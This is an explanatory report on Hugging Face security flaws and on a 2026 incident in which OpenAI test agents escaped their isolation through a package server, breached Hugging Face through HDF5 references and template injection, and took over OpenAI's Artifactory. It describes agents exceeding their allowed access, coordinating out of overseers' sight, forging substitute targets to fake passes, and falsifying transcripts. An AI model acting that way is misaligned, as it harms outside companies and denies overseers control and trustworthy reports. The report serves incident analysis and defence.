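Düzgün found five malicious models among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. The 2024 scan found one in 7,700. That rate is about 80 times higher, but the two scans looked for different things, so the difference doesn't show that the hub has become safer. Düzgün counted malicious GGUF files. That count would not have included one copy of the crypto-mining model that was still online at the end of October, or the 13 repositories in ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which an AI agent had uploaded and Hugging Face disabled on 24 November.

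These figures count only the uploads that somebody detected. Tests inflate the number of apparent attacks because many of their makers don't bother to hide them, while careful attackers lower it by avoiding detection. Pluto Security made its first discovery because the attacker made a mistake, and there is no way to know how many others didn't. JFrog's 10 real attacks in 2024 are therefore a minimum, and the true number could be slightly higher or many times higher.

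Download figures are also a poor measure of victims. Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, and attackers can inflate the number to make a model look popular. A download also doesn't show that anyone ran the file, or that it worked on their computer. The $5,000 in the miner's wallet is better evidence of success than the 28,412 downloads, though it leaves out whatever the attacker gained from the reverse shells.

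These scans would probably miss an upload aimed at the hub's own servers. Such a file doesn't need downloads, likes or a convincing name, so its owner can keep it in a private repository, where outside researchers can't scan it, and delete it once the hub has opened it. The known cases come from researchers who published what they had done and from changes Hugging Face made to its services.

### The converter that had to open pickles

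To help people stop using pickle, Hugging Face ran a public service that converted PyTorch models to safetensors. Anyone could enter the name of a public model's repository, whether or not they owned it. The service downloaded and converted the model, and an official bot called SFconvertbot then sent the result to the repository's owner as a proposed change.

The service had to read the pickle to convert it. HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in February 2024, shows that the service used PyTorch's ordinary loader, which at that time called whatever functions the file named. The programmers knew about the danger, and the conversion program displayed a safety warning and waited for confirmation when someone ran it by hand. But the web service ran the same code with nobody there to read a warning. Almost a year before HiddenLayer's report, an audit of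 safetensors, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), had listed the conversion program as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution.

HiddenLayer's researchers first tested their attack on their own copy of the service. They then gave the real service a model they had altered. The model's code ran on the server and could contact a computer outside Hugging Face. The service kept the bot's access token in the same environment because the bot needed it to send proposals. An attacker could have used this token to propose changes to any repository on the site as an official Hugging Face bot.

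Many owners would probably have accepted such a proposal. The bot had made 42,657 contributions, and organisations including Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. Google had accepted the bot's proposal for a model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, but had rejected someone else's change to that model's README. An owner who wanted to check a proposal would have needed a program to compare millions of numbers, since nobody can spot tampering by looking at a file of weights.

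HiddenLayer also argued that an attacker could have changed the running converter to tamper with every model submitted afterwards, and could have stolen the tokens of users who converted private models. The evidence for this is weaker, because the researchers showed that such a change persisted between visits only in their own imitation of the service on Hugging Face, and inferred that the real one would behave the same way. They did not take the bot's token or alter anyone's model. They saw no sign of tampering with the Google model, but could not rule out that someone had used the weakness before them.

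Hugging Face had put the converter in a sandbox, which protected the rest of its servers. But it mistakenly assumed that this was enough, even though the most valuable thing, the bot's token, was inside the sandbox. HiddenLayer told Hugging Face about the flaw before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards. PyTorch's current default loader, the weights-only unpickler, would reject a file like HiddenLayer's.

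### A model that got out of the service running it

In April 2024, the cloud security company Wiz published research on another service, Hugging Face's Inference API, which lets visitors try out a model on the website. A Hugging Face server has to load the model to answer a visitor's question. The server would load a pickle file even if the hub's scanner had marked it as dangerous, because many users still relied on the format.

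The researchers changed a copy of GPT-2 so that it would run their code when loaded, then uploaded it as a private model. When they sent it a prompt, Hugging Face's server loaded the model, which let them run commands on the server. The model still responded normally to ordinary prompts.

The researchers' code was running in a container on a cluster hosted by Amazon. Machines in such a cluster get their credentials from an internal Amazon service, which answers only requests from the machine itself. But the service couldn't distinguish the machine from a container running on it, so it gave the researchers the machine's credentials, which let them read secrets stored in the cluster. According to a shorter account by Wiz, other customers' models, datasets and demonstration apps were also accessible.

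Hugging Face had assumed that the container would keep customers' models separate. Wiz's researchers had seen the same weak setting at other companies, often because it was the default, and had used it as a puzzle in a public hacking contest. They recommended a stricter setting that stops containers from reaching the credentials service.

Wiz researchers found a second flaw, this one in Spaces, Hugging Face's service for demonstration apps. A user supplies instructions for building an app, and Hugging Face follows them to make a container image and runs the app from it. Running apps were well isolated, but the building step, which also carries out the user's instructions, was less so. From there, the researchers could reach the internal store where Hugging Face kept finished images for many customers, and could overwrite all of them. An attacker could have replaced other people's apps with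 altered versions. Hugging Face relied on the store being internal to protect it, and Wiz recommended requiring a login even for internal stores.

Hugging Face replied in a post that it had resolved all the issues and had separated the systems that run models more strictly from the rest. It had also begun using Wiz's products to check its cloud settings. This probably helped, but it also means that the public assurance about the repair comes from the company that made the mistake and one of its suppliers. The repair didn't cover every route to cluster credentials, since the agents in July 2026 reached them through dataset processing.

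In the same post, Hugging Face explained why it still accepted pickle. It chose warnings, scans and encouragement to use safetensors as a middle course between banning the format and doing nothing. It didn't rule out a future ban, and complained that large technology and security companies had left it to do most of the work. More than two years later, people can still upload pickle files. A ban would have stopped Wiz's model, but not Wiz's attack on Spaces, a service which exists to run users' instructions.

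Wiz stressed that other companies running customers' models face the same problem. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two flaws in a Google service. An attack using one of them would start with a malicious model in a public repository.

### Dataset scripts, from preview to removal

Wiz and HiddenLayer had to get Hugging Face's services to open their files by querying a model or requesting a conversion. When the dataset viewer still supported loading scripts, it ran them automatically. This was safe only if the scripts did nothing except read data.

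Hugging Face disabled the viewer for datasets that require running Python code sometime before July 2025. The staff member who announced this in *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution* gave no details of the abuse that had prompted it. *Models Are Codes* reports 9 malicious dataset scripts, most of them probably meant for users who would load the datasets on their own computers.

The staff member wrote that the switch-off was temporary and that the company was looking for a long-term solution. The company eventually removed scripts from the datasets library in version 4.0 (July 2025), which protected users' own computers as well as the hub.

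Some older datasets then stopped working. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, a user tries to load a well-known collection of labelled news text and gets an error saying that scripts are no longer supported. Another user suggests using a copy of the dataset that has no script or returning to version 3.6.0 of the library. A reply in *Dataset scripts are no longer supported* also recommends an older version. Downgrading lets the dataset load, but it also lets the library run strangers' scripts again. People can still write and run scripts for their own data, which is much less risky because they know who wrote them.

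The hub's viewer now reads only data files and the configuration that describes them. Neither is supposed to contain a program, but the agents that broke in a year later used both.

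## How did AI agents break into Hugging Face through its dataset processing?

On Saturday 11 July 2026, an AI agent uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face, and three minutes later one of the company's servers gave it internal credentials. That afternoon, another dataset made a server run an agent's command. By early Sunday, agents had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters.

The agents were taking part in a test at OpenAI. Nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI only worked out on 20 July that they had done so.

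### From a security test to other people's accounts

The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with such attacks, according to its technical report of 26 August 2026.

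METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on the same day. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, wrote it with one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks on 7 July. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also available to the public with its filters on.

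OpenAI had given the agents no direct internet access, but they got it by exploiting flaws in an internal package server, where they also left messages for one another. Some of them then looked for material that could help them pass the test. Hugging Face was an obvious place to search because many researchers keep models, datasets and test results there.

On 9 July, one agent found a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar benchmark. The owner had restricted access, so the agent asked the others whether anyone had a Hugging Face credential. The next morning, another agent found 14 credentials in a public dataset on Hugging Face. Users often leave tokens in public files by accident, for example by uploading a program's records without noticing a token in them.

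All 14 tokens allowed their holder to upload files in the owner's name. Other agents tried to register their own accounts, but OpenAI told METR that it had not seen any succeed, and Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots. A human attacker wouldn't have needed the tokens, because anyone with an ordinary account can upload a dataset, and the flaws the agents went on to exploit were in the processing that follows.

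The agents also used a computer outside OpenAI as a base. A customer of Modal, which rents out computing power, was running a CyberGym application there that accepted requests from anyone without a login. On 9 July, agents took control of the application and used it to send requests and store tools. Hugging Face later amended its account to make clear that nobody had hacked Modal itself, according to Forlini's (2026) report for Fortune, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

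The owners of the customer's application and the 14 tokens had left them where strangers could use them. OpenAI (2026) later updated the statement in which it first took responsibility, adding that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four services as part of the incident. They used one account to relay requests and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two.

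### A dataset that returned the server's own files

The first attack on Hugging Face's servers relied on the fact that HDF5 files can refer to numbers stored in another file. At 03:12 UTC on 11 July, an agent made an HDF5 file that listed a file on Hugging Face's server as the source of its numbers.

The agent uploaded the HDF5 file in a dataset at 04:35 and asked the dataset viewer for the first rows at 04:38. A worker opened the file, followed the reference in it, and returned the worker's own settings as if they were the uploader's data. These settings included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems (the live systems that serve its users) and for its cloud storage.

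No code from the file ran. The file was valid, the HDF5 library worked as documented, and the preview showed the data it received. The mistake was allowing a stranger's file to specify which of the server's files to read.

HDF Group's *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* calls this a "confused deputy" problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its authority on the outsider's behalf. HDF Group, which maintains the format, argues that this was not a vulnerability in HDF5, because the feature is documented and has existed since version 1.0.0.

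OpenAI's summary of its findings, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calls the flaw a zero-day, meaning the software's maker didn't know about it when it was first exploited. It locates the flaw in Hugging Face's handling of HDF5 files, which is consistent with HDF5 having worked as designed. Hugging Face had not noticed what that design allowed on a server that reads strangers' files. Other companies therefore can't count on an update to HDF5 to protect them. The neural network library Keras had a similar flaw in how it loaded model weights.

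HDF Group recommends that services reject files with such references unless they need those references. A service can also list the references without following them, or limit which files the reading program may open. The same precautions should cover HDF5's other ways of loading outside material, such as plugins and links to other files. HDF Group has since asked service operators which features they need and what a mode for untrusted files should block.

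By 05:04, less than half an hour after the worker returned its settings, the credentials were on the agents' message board. Other agents repeated the attack with their own files and began to download private data. One used a credential from the board to get cloud storage keys, tested them and reported that they worked. METR estimates that about a fifth of the agents active on the board were working on Hugging Face before the flaw was confirmed, and that over 90% eventually worked on it.

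That afternoon, an agent found another flaw in the way a worker read HDF5. A file made the worker return a small amount of adjacent memory along with the data. A parser can usually prevent this kind of memory error by checking stated sizes before it reads. Such a leak gives an attacker whatever is stored nearby, which is much less convenient than choosing a file by name. OpenAI lists this leak as a separate technique that the agents developed in parallel.

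### Configuration text that ran as code

The first flaw only let agents read a worker's files, while the second let them run commands on it.

The vulnerability was a template injection. One type of dataset configuration lists pieces of data that may be spread over many files, and it can use templates to avoid repeating a long address thousands of times. The worker filled in these templates with Jinja, the Python template engine, but without Jinja's sandbox, so an uploader's text could call functions on the worker.

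An agent first confirmed, without running a command, that this would work. Another attempt soon followed, and at 16:07 UTC a worker ran an agent's command for the first time. The command ran with the worker's privileges, so the agent could use whatever the worker could reach on Hugging Face's internal network.

The programmers had apparently assumed that configuration only describes data. Hugging Face had dropped loading scripts a year earlier because they let uploaders run Python on other people's machines, but the template engine let them do so again through a file that looks like a list of settings. The fix is to treat uploaded text as plain text, or at least to use the sandbox.

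According to Elastic, both attacks targeted the same loader, the part of the worker that reads data as the dataset's configuration directs. An operator who had asked what that loader would do with a hostile configuration might have found both flaws. The flaws still needed separate fixes, because neither running the template in Jinja's sandbox nor rejecting HDF5 references would have stopped both attacks.

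| Time on 11 July (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 03:12 | An agent makes the HDF5 file |
| 04:35 | The agent uploads it to Hugging Face |
| 04:38 | A worker returns its own settings, including credentials |
| 05:04 | The credentials appear on the agents' message board |
| 15:04 | A different HDF5 file makes a worker return part of its memory |
| 15:31 | An agent prepares the template injection |
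| 16:07 | A worker runs an agent's command for the first time |
| 17:58 | Agents have run code on several workers and hold more cloud credentials |
| 20:18 | Agents have a key to the company's internal network |

The agents obtained their first credentials three minutes after an upload, but took another eleven and a half hours to run a command. On a weekday, that gap would have given Hugging Face most of a working day to respond, but this happened on a Saturday. A preview request that returns text instead of numbers also would not normally trigger an urgent alert.

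### How far the agents got

The agents used the credentials they found to take over a machine underlying the workers and then to reach other clusters. OpenAI reports that they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

The agents' administrator-level access differed between clusters. Around midnight, an agent could view what an administrator could in one cluster but could not change anything there. Early on Sunday, agents started a container in another cluster with access to the files and processes of its host machine, a much more dangerous level of access. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol also repeated the template injection on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for that machine, but the cluster denied its requests for wider access and stored secrets.

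By the time the intrusion ended, the agents had

- run code on 41 production workers,
- gained full control of at least one production machine,
- downloaded four private code repositories, and
- collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, source code, the internal network and the staff messaging system.

The agents had also copied some private data. Much of the data OpenAI describes came from benchmarks, which fits what the agents were looking for. They downloaded a private 731-megabyte CyberGym file, and one agent read ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. A GPT-5.6 Sol agent also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, where other visitors to the site could have read them.

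Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. An animated replay that the company published, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks it down by day:

| Day in July | Recovered actions |
|---|---|
| 9 (Thursday) | 3,779 |
| 10 (Friday) | 1,135 |
| 11 (Saturday) | 7,677 |
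| 12 (Sunday) | 3,892 |
| 13 (Monday) | 1,130 |

More than a quarter of the 17,600 actions date from 9 and 10 July, before any worker had returned a secret, and Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 failed. The total is therefore not the number of things the agents did inside Hugging Face. It may also omit actions, because Hugging Face could count only what it recovered from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to a passage quoted by skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

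About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack. METR's count includes agents that worked on it only briefly before moving on, so the 700 did not all work steadily through the weekend. Several agents repeated work that others had already done.

At around 01:30 on Sunday, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the agents shut them down, because so many stopped at once and none had discussed running out of time. The shutdown was apparently not a response to the attack, since OpenAI didn't yet know about it.

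The remaining agents still did serious damage. On Sunday afternoon, they collected more credentials, including some for production databases, from workers in four cloud regions. They downloaded the source code shortly before 01:00 on Monday. Once valid credentials were on the message board, the attack no longer needed hundreds of participants or the agents that had discovered the flaws.

### What Hugging Face found untouched

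On 16 July, Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or demonstration apps. It had also checked its container images and published software packages and found them clean. This was probably the most important finding for users, because an attacker who can alter a popular model or library can reach every computer that downloads it.

On 13 July, the agents changed one of Hugging Face's private source repositories, proposed merging the change, and got an automated build process to run their code. According to OpenAI, the change never entered the main code, a release or the live site. OpenAI's report also describes agents storing private data they had taken in public dataset repositories, so the finding that public datasets were intact should be read as applying to the files people download, not to everything on the public site.

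Adrien Carreira, one of the Hugging Face employees who reconstructed the attack, found the agent fairly cautious. According to Forlini, he said it made every destructive request to the company's cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. This is reassuring about what happened in July, but nothing in his description suggests that the systems would have refused the same requests without the dry-run setting.

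In its first account, Hugging Face confirmed that the intruders had accessed "a limited set of internal datasets." It was still examining whether the intrusion had affected customers or partners, and promised to contact any who were affected.

### Detection and repair

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. The company uses a language model to separate real threats from routine noise in its security alerts, and it says that several signals together revealed the attack. Hugging Face revoked credentials on 13 July, and Modal closed off the application that the agents had been using as a base. The transcripts METR reviewed show that agents noticed their keys had stopped working, and that one attributed this to maintenance and decided to wait.

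The agents' last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC that Monday, nearly 58 hours after the first worker had returned its settings. This is a quick response by the standards of corporate break-ins, but the agents had needed only about a third of that time to gain administrator-level access. The weekend seems to have slowed the response. Hugging Face announced that serious alerts would now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not always done so before.

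By 16 July, Hugging Face had closed both ways in. It rebuilt the machines the agents had controlled, revoked the credentials they had touched and began replacing others as a precaution. It also reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. The attack had started with tokens that users had published themselves, so this advice was useful whatever the agents had taken from Hugging Face's servers.

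Replacing credentials was as necessary as repairing the loader, because the first flaw had exposed secrets that would have kept working from anywhere even after the company stopped workers from following references in HDF5 files.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it could tell from the speed and number of actions that an AI system was responsible, but it did not know which one. It suggested that the attacker had used either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model without safeguards. It did not publicly raise the possibility that a leading AI company might be attacking it by accident.

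OpenAI read the announcement and contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about its own package server. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the test that afternoon, but at first saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service, and wrote to Hugging Face so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them while responding to the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI realised when it received this reply that both companies were investigating the same incident.

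Other evidence also linked the agents to the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents had kept their files. Later, the agents' own transcripts showed them carrying out the attack, leaving little doubt about who was responsible.

When OpenAI told the public on 21 July, it said that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which is accurate but flattering. The team had discovered an attack on OpenAI's own systems, six days after the agents lost their access to Hugging Face. It connected that attack to the Hugging Face break-in because Hugging Face had already published an account of the break-in and could compare credentials. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, as many companies do, OpenAI might have remained unaware of the break-in for much longer.

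### Where the accounts differ

The first public description of the attack was partly wrong. On 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that a malicious dataset had used "two code-execution paths", one in a dataset loader and the other a template injection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) repeated this five days later. Hugging Face's fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), corrected the description on 27 July, as Elastic points out. Only the template injection ran code, while the dataset loader path used an HDF5 file to disclose the contents of files.

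OpenAI's report agrees with the correction that the agent did not run any commands on the server with the first technique. The later version is more credible because Hugging Face wrote its first account within days of ending the attack, while the later accounts draw on records of what the agents sent and what the workers returned. A company that read only the first account might check that uploaded files can't run code and conclude that it was safe, but the agents stole their first production credentials without running any code.

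The accounts also differ on smaller points. OpenAI counts 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials, while METR mentions two that an agent found and posted at once, which may have been the first. OpenAI's summary illustrates the first code execution with a note in which an agent gives the time as 17:24, but the technical report gives 16:07. METR's estimate of about 16:00 supports the earlier time, so the note probably describes a later success. The companies also emphasize the search for answers to the test, whereas METR found that the agents were mainly trying to find out how it would be scored.

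### How far the accounts can be trusted

Hugging Face's own staff produced its reconstruction, with contributions from OpenAI. They used language models to go through the recovered actions, which let them finish in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI based its report on its internal logs and the agents' transcripts. The security company CrowdStrike, which was advising OpenAI's outside lawyers, checked the report's main findings. Each company was describing its own failure and had an interest in how it looked. Still, OpenAI's report includes much that is embarrassing to OpenAI, and the two companies could check each other's claims against separate records.

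METR and Redwood Research were the most independent. They took no payment, although OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, the three researchers examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. They traced a random sample of messages back to the transcripts and concluded that they had well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board by author, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself.

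The researchers report several limits to their investigation. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They could not question the research model that led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down. The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so they reconstructed the times and checked their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Some agents had also falsified small parts of their own transcripts.

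The amount of text was the most awkward limit. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), far more than the three researchers could get through, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, the analysis failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. The researchers saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

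METR's report is therefore good evidence for the order of events and the rough number of agents, which the researchers could check against the messages. The figures of 41 workers and four code repositories still depend on the two companies' own investigations, because the extent of the break-in was outside the agreed scope and METR relied on the companies for technical details of what happened inside Hugging Face.

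## How did agents use OpenAI's own package server against it?

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that broke into Hugging Face off the internet. It gave them a package server instead, which ran JFrog's Artifactory on OpenAI's own machines. Agents took control of this server twice in under three weeks, the first time before the attack on Hugging Face began. In July they got the server to process artifacts they had made, much the same approach as they used against Hugging Face.

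### Why an isolated agent has a package server

An agent that writes software needs packages written by other people. To read a spreadsheet in Python, for example, it will usually install a library, which the installer downloads from a public site by default. Without access to packages, the agent can't do many ordinary tasks, but giving it internet access would also let it look up answers or contact strangers' computers.

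OpenAI's research containers gave agents a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages, with network rules that varied from task to task. When an agent installed a package, its container requested it from a package server, Artifactory, instead of contacting the public site directly. OpenAI wanted fewer outside connections and more reliable installations, since a public site can be slow or unavailable.

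### What the server does automatically

Artifactory stores its copy of each library under the library's name and gives that copy to every agent that later requests the name. If 10,000 agents install the same 20-megabyte library, the lab downloads it once and saves almost 200 gigabytes of traffic.

The server also has to read some of what it stores. A package comes with a description that gives its name, version and the other packages it needs, and installers rely on an index of these descriptions. Most programming languages have their own format for them. JFrog's *Artifactory Self-Managed Releases* mentions more than 20 kinds of package, and the release of 27 July 2026 added three, two of them for add-ons to AI agents. The same notes describe a bug, fixed in June, where a single archive that wasn't a valid Swift package could crash the indexing of a whole repository of packages for Swift,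 Apple's programming language.

The package server ingests files automatically, much as a worker on a hub opens files that strangers upload, but it does so inside the laboratory. When an agent asks for a file that somebody has published on an outside site, the server fetches and stores it, and may also read it. The server has internet access that the agent lacks, and other machines in the laboratory run the software it supplies.

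To exploit this, an agent needs somewhere outside to publish its own file. By 9 July the agents could use a customer's account for this, at an artifact storage company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. Willison writes that they found the account's credential in a public archive of leaked posts from Pastebin, a site for sharing text.

### Warnings from May to July

The first signs of trouble appeared during ordinary training, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on Google Drive files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch the files, but wrote a file to the server in the process. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!"

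Other agents found such notes and added their own. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given them all the same Artifactory credential, which let them write files. By 26 May, agents had also exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden connections.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run became administrators of the server by forging a token. Artifactory, the server's software, gives each user a token with a digital signature so that it can detect forgeries. An old part of the software did not check the signature properly and exchanged the agents' forged administrator token for a genuine one. The agents created a permanent account for themselves. Until 4 July, they also installed plugins, which are scripts that extend what the server can do, and used them to run commands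 on it.

The next day, 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network addresses to see which services answer. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to get into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run.

The responders may have reached that decision because ExploitGym asks agents to break into programs, so signs of an attack are normal while it runs. But the test asked the agents to attack their assigned targets, and the responders already knew that they were doing something else with a server that many other experiments relied on. If the responders had looked more closely at the server, they might have found the agents' administrator account, which was a day old.

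The agents' activity then overloaded Artifactory, which stopped working late on 4 July. This time responders found the unauthorised account, the plugins and changes to the server's settings. On 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised installation offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over that day and the next it

- removed the shared credential from new experiments,
- blocked the vulnerable parts of the server,
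- restricted the kinds of request agents could make, and
- reported the flaw to JFrog.

Security tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new message board by the following evening. They wrote their messages in the names of folders on the server. According to Willison's timeline, they did this through a part of Artifactory that required no login, so removing the shared credential did not prevent it.

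OpenAI writes that the leaders of its incident response did not realise at the time that the message board existed or how much the communication mattered. The responders of 27 June had identified the board, so the information apparently did not reach the people deciding whether to resume. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The repairs dealt with the flaw the agents had used. That would have been reasonable for an ordinary bug, but these agents had spent weeks looking for other uses for the server, and the same kind of agent went back to work on it within two days.

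### A substitute under a trusted name

In ExploitGym, the program an agent must attack runs in its own container. OpenAI's systems start this container from an image, which they can request from Artifactory by name. Whoever controls what Artifactory stores under that name can therefore control what runs in the container.

From 9 July, an agent used this to try to replace its target. Agents put an altered image in the Organization 1 account, and a flaw in Artifactory let the agent store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym image. One part of the server determined where to fetch the image from and another determined where to store it, and the two interpreted the same request differently. The programmers had apparently assumed that the two would agree, so that anything stored under a trusted name would have come from the trusted source.

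If OpenAI's systems had then started or restarted the target, they could have downloaded the substitute and run it automatically. The agent would have controlled its own target without breaking in. METR and Redwood Research found that this was part of a larger project on the message board. For impossible tasks, agents built modified versions of the targets that had the weakness the task described. They wanted to appear to have solved the task in the intended way because they believed the scorer would check. If this had worked, it would have produced false passes in a test that OpenAI uses to help decide which safeguards a model needs.

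The agents seem to have failed at the last step. OpenAI confirmed that the altered image was in the cache under the trusted name, but found no evidence that any workload had downloaded or run it. METR and Redwood Research also never saw the server supply a modified target. The agents had tried hard to make this happen, and some volunteered to crash their own targets to see whether modified ones would replace them, even though they would almost certainly fail their tasks otherwise. The failure of these trials is fairly good evidence that the server supplied no modified targets up to 13 July, where METR's investigation ended. The only evidence for the days after that is OpenAI's own search.

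The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2026-66384. JFrog classes it as a path error, meaning that a user could write data outside the intended folder. It released a fix on 12 August. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026), a copy of JFrog's entry, gives the flaw a severity of only 5.3 out of 10, partly because an attacker needs an account and some unusual conditions. The score measures harm to the server's own data, so it is a poor guide to what could happen if another machine ran the substitute.

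The US cybersecurity agency CISA took the flaw more seriously. On 27 August, the agency added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and set a deadline of 10 September for fixing it, according to AI Analytics' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026). OpenAI had published its technical report the day before, so the listing may refer to OpenAI's own agents and does not show that anyone else had used the flaw.

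### A package that ran code while the server read it

The second attack of this kind gave agents control of the server. On 13 July, they put a gem, the standard package for the programming language Ruby, in the Organization 1 account and had Artifactory fetch and store it. When Artifactory processed the gem, it rebuilt objects from the data inside before checking that this was safe. The data made the server run the agents' code.

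This was unsafe deserialization, the same weakness that makes pickle files dangerous. The programmers had included a check, but the server ran it too late to help. A package server only needs a few facts about each package it stores, such as its name and dependencies, and it could read those from a format that can't call functions.

Once their code was running on the server, the agents copied the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens, which let them make as many valid tokens as they liked. Deleting their accounts would not have kept them out, because the server would have accepted new tokens signed with that key until OpenAI replaced it.

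JFrog fixed a flaw that matches this description, CVE-2026-65617, on 27 July. Its severity is 8.8 out of 10. A week later, OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-65617* (2026) still listed no fix, an estimated chance of exploitation below 1%, and no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. OpenAI's agents had exploited it three weeks earlier. OpenAI had said publicly that its models had used previously unknown flaws in a package server, but had not yet said which ones. An administrator who relied on the database to decide what to update first could easily have left this flaw for later.

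### From the package server to a cluster

The next alert that OpenAI describes came on 19 July, six days after the agents copied the signing key. By then they had taken full control of the machine running one of the Artifactory containers, using a recently published Linux flaw that had not been fixed there. From that machine they could move through the systems connected to it.

In a separate run on the same day, agents based on a different unreleased model found the stolen signing key in the server's cache, along with code for forging tokens. Earlier agents had left both in places that anyone could read without logging in. The new agents used them to become administrators of Artifactory, as earlier agents had, and then took administrator control of a cluster that OpenAI ran in the cloud.

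This gave the agents tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage identities in its cloud. They also created public entry points that may have exposed a limited part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to internet traffic. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products, and says that neither the image substitution nor the cluster takeover contributed to the Hugging Face break-in.

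The cache had preserved what the later agents needed, so they did not have to find a new flaw in Artifactory. Ending the earlier runs would not have cleared the cache. To stop such an attack, an operator has to end the runs and also search or erase the storage that the attackers could write to, which is awkward when the same storage holds packages that many experiments need.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. OpenAI wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also stopped giving its research containers access to Artifactory. This response was much more thorough than the one in early July, when OpenAI closed the known holes and resumed testing within two days.

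### JFrog's fixes

JFrog released fixes for these flaws over the following weeks. In its release notes, it linked three of them and a later plugin change to what agents had done.

| JFrog's release | What it changed | When agents had used it |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Stricter checks of token signatures | 26 June |
| 27 July | Safer reading of Ruby packages | 13 July |
| 12 August | Fix for images stored in the wrong place | From 9 July |
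| 5 September | No remote installation of plugins by default | 26 June to 4 July |

The first fix came nine days after OpenAI's report of 6 July. JFrog writes in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event. This can only be true if the first event was the outage and "fully patched" refers only to the flaws that the two companies knew about. Agents had been administrators of the server for more than a week before the outage, and they exploited another flaw within days of the repair.

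JFrog updated the servers it runs for customers, but customers who run Artifactory on their own machines, as OpenAI did, had to install the new versions themselves. JFrog warned in its notes for 27 July that the flaws could be critical in combination if a customer has switched on anonymous access, which lets people use the server without logging in. Anonymous access is off by default, and JFrog advises against it for production servers. OpenAI reported that parts of its cache were readable anonymously, so it seems to have allowed at least some anonymous access.

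The 27 July release fixed nine flaws. JFrog's release notes don't name who found them, but its public entry for each flaw does. According to a count by the news site BleepingComputer, cited in ToolsLib (2026), OpenAI found eight of the nine. MITRE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026) credits the ninth to Uri Katz of the security company Oligo.

OpenAI's researchers also found at least four of the 21 flaws that JFrog fixed in its newest version on 12 August:

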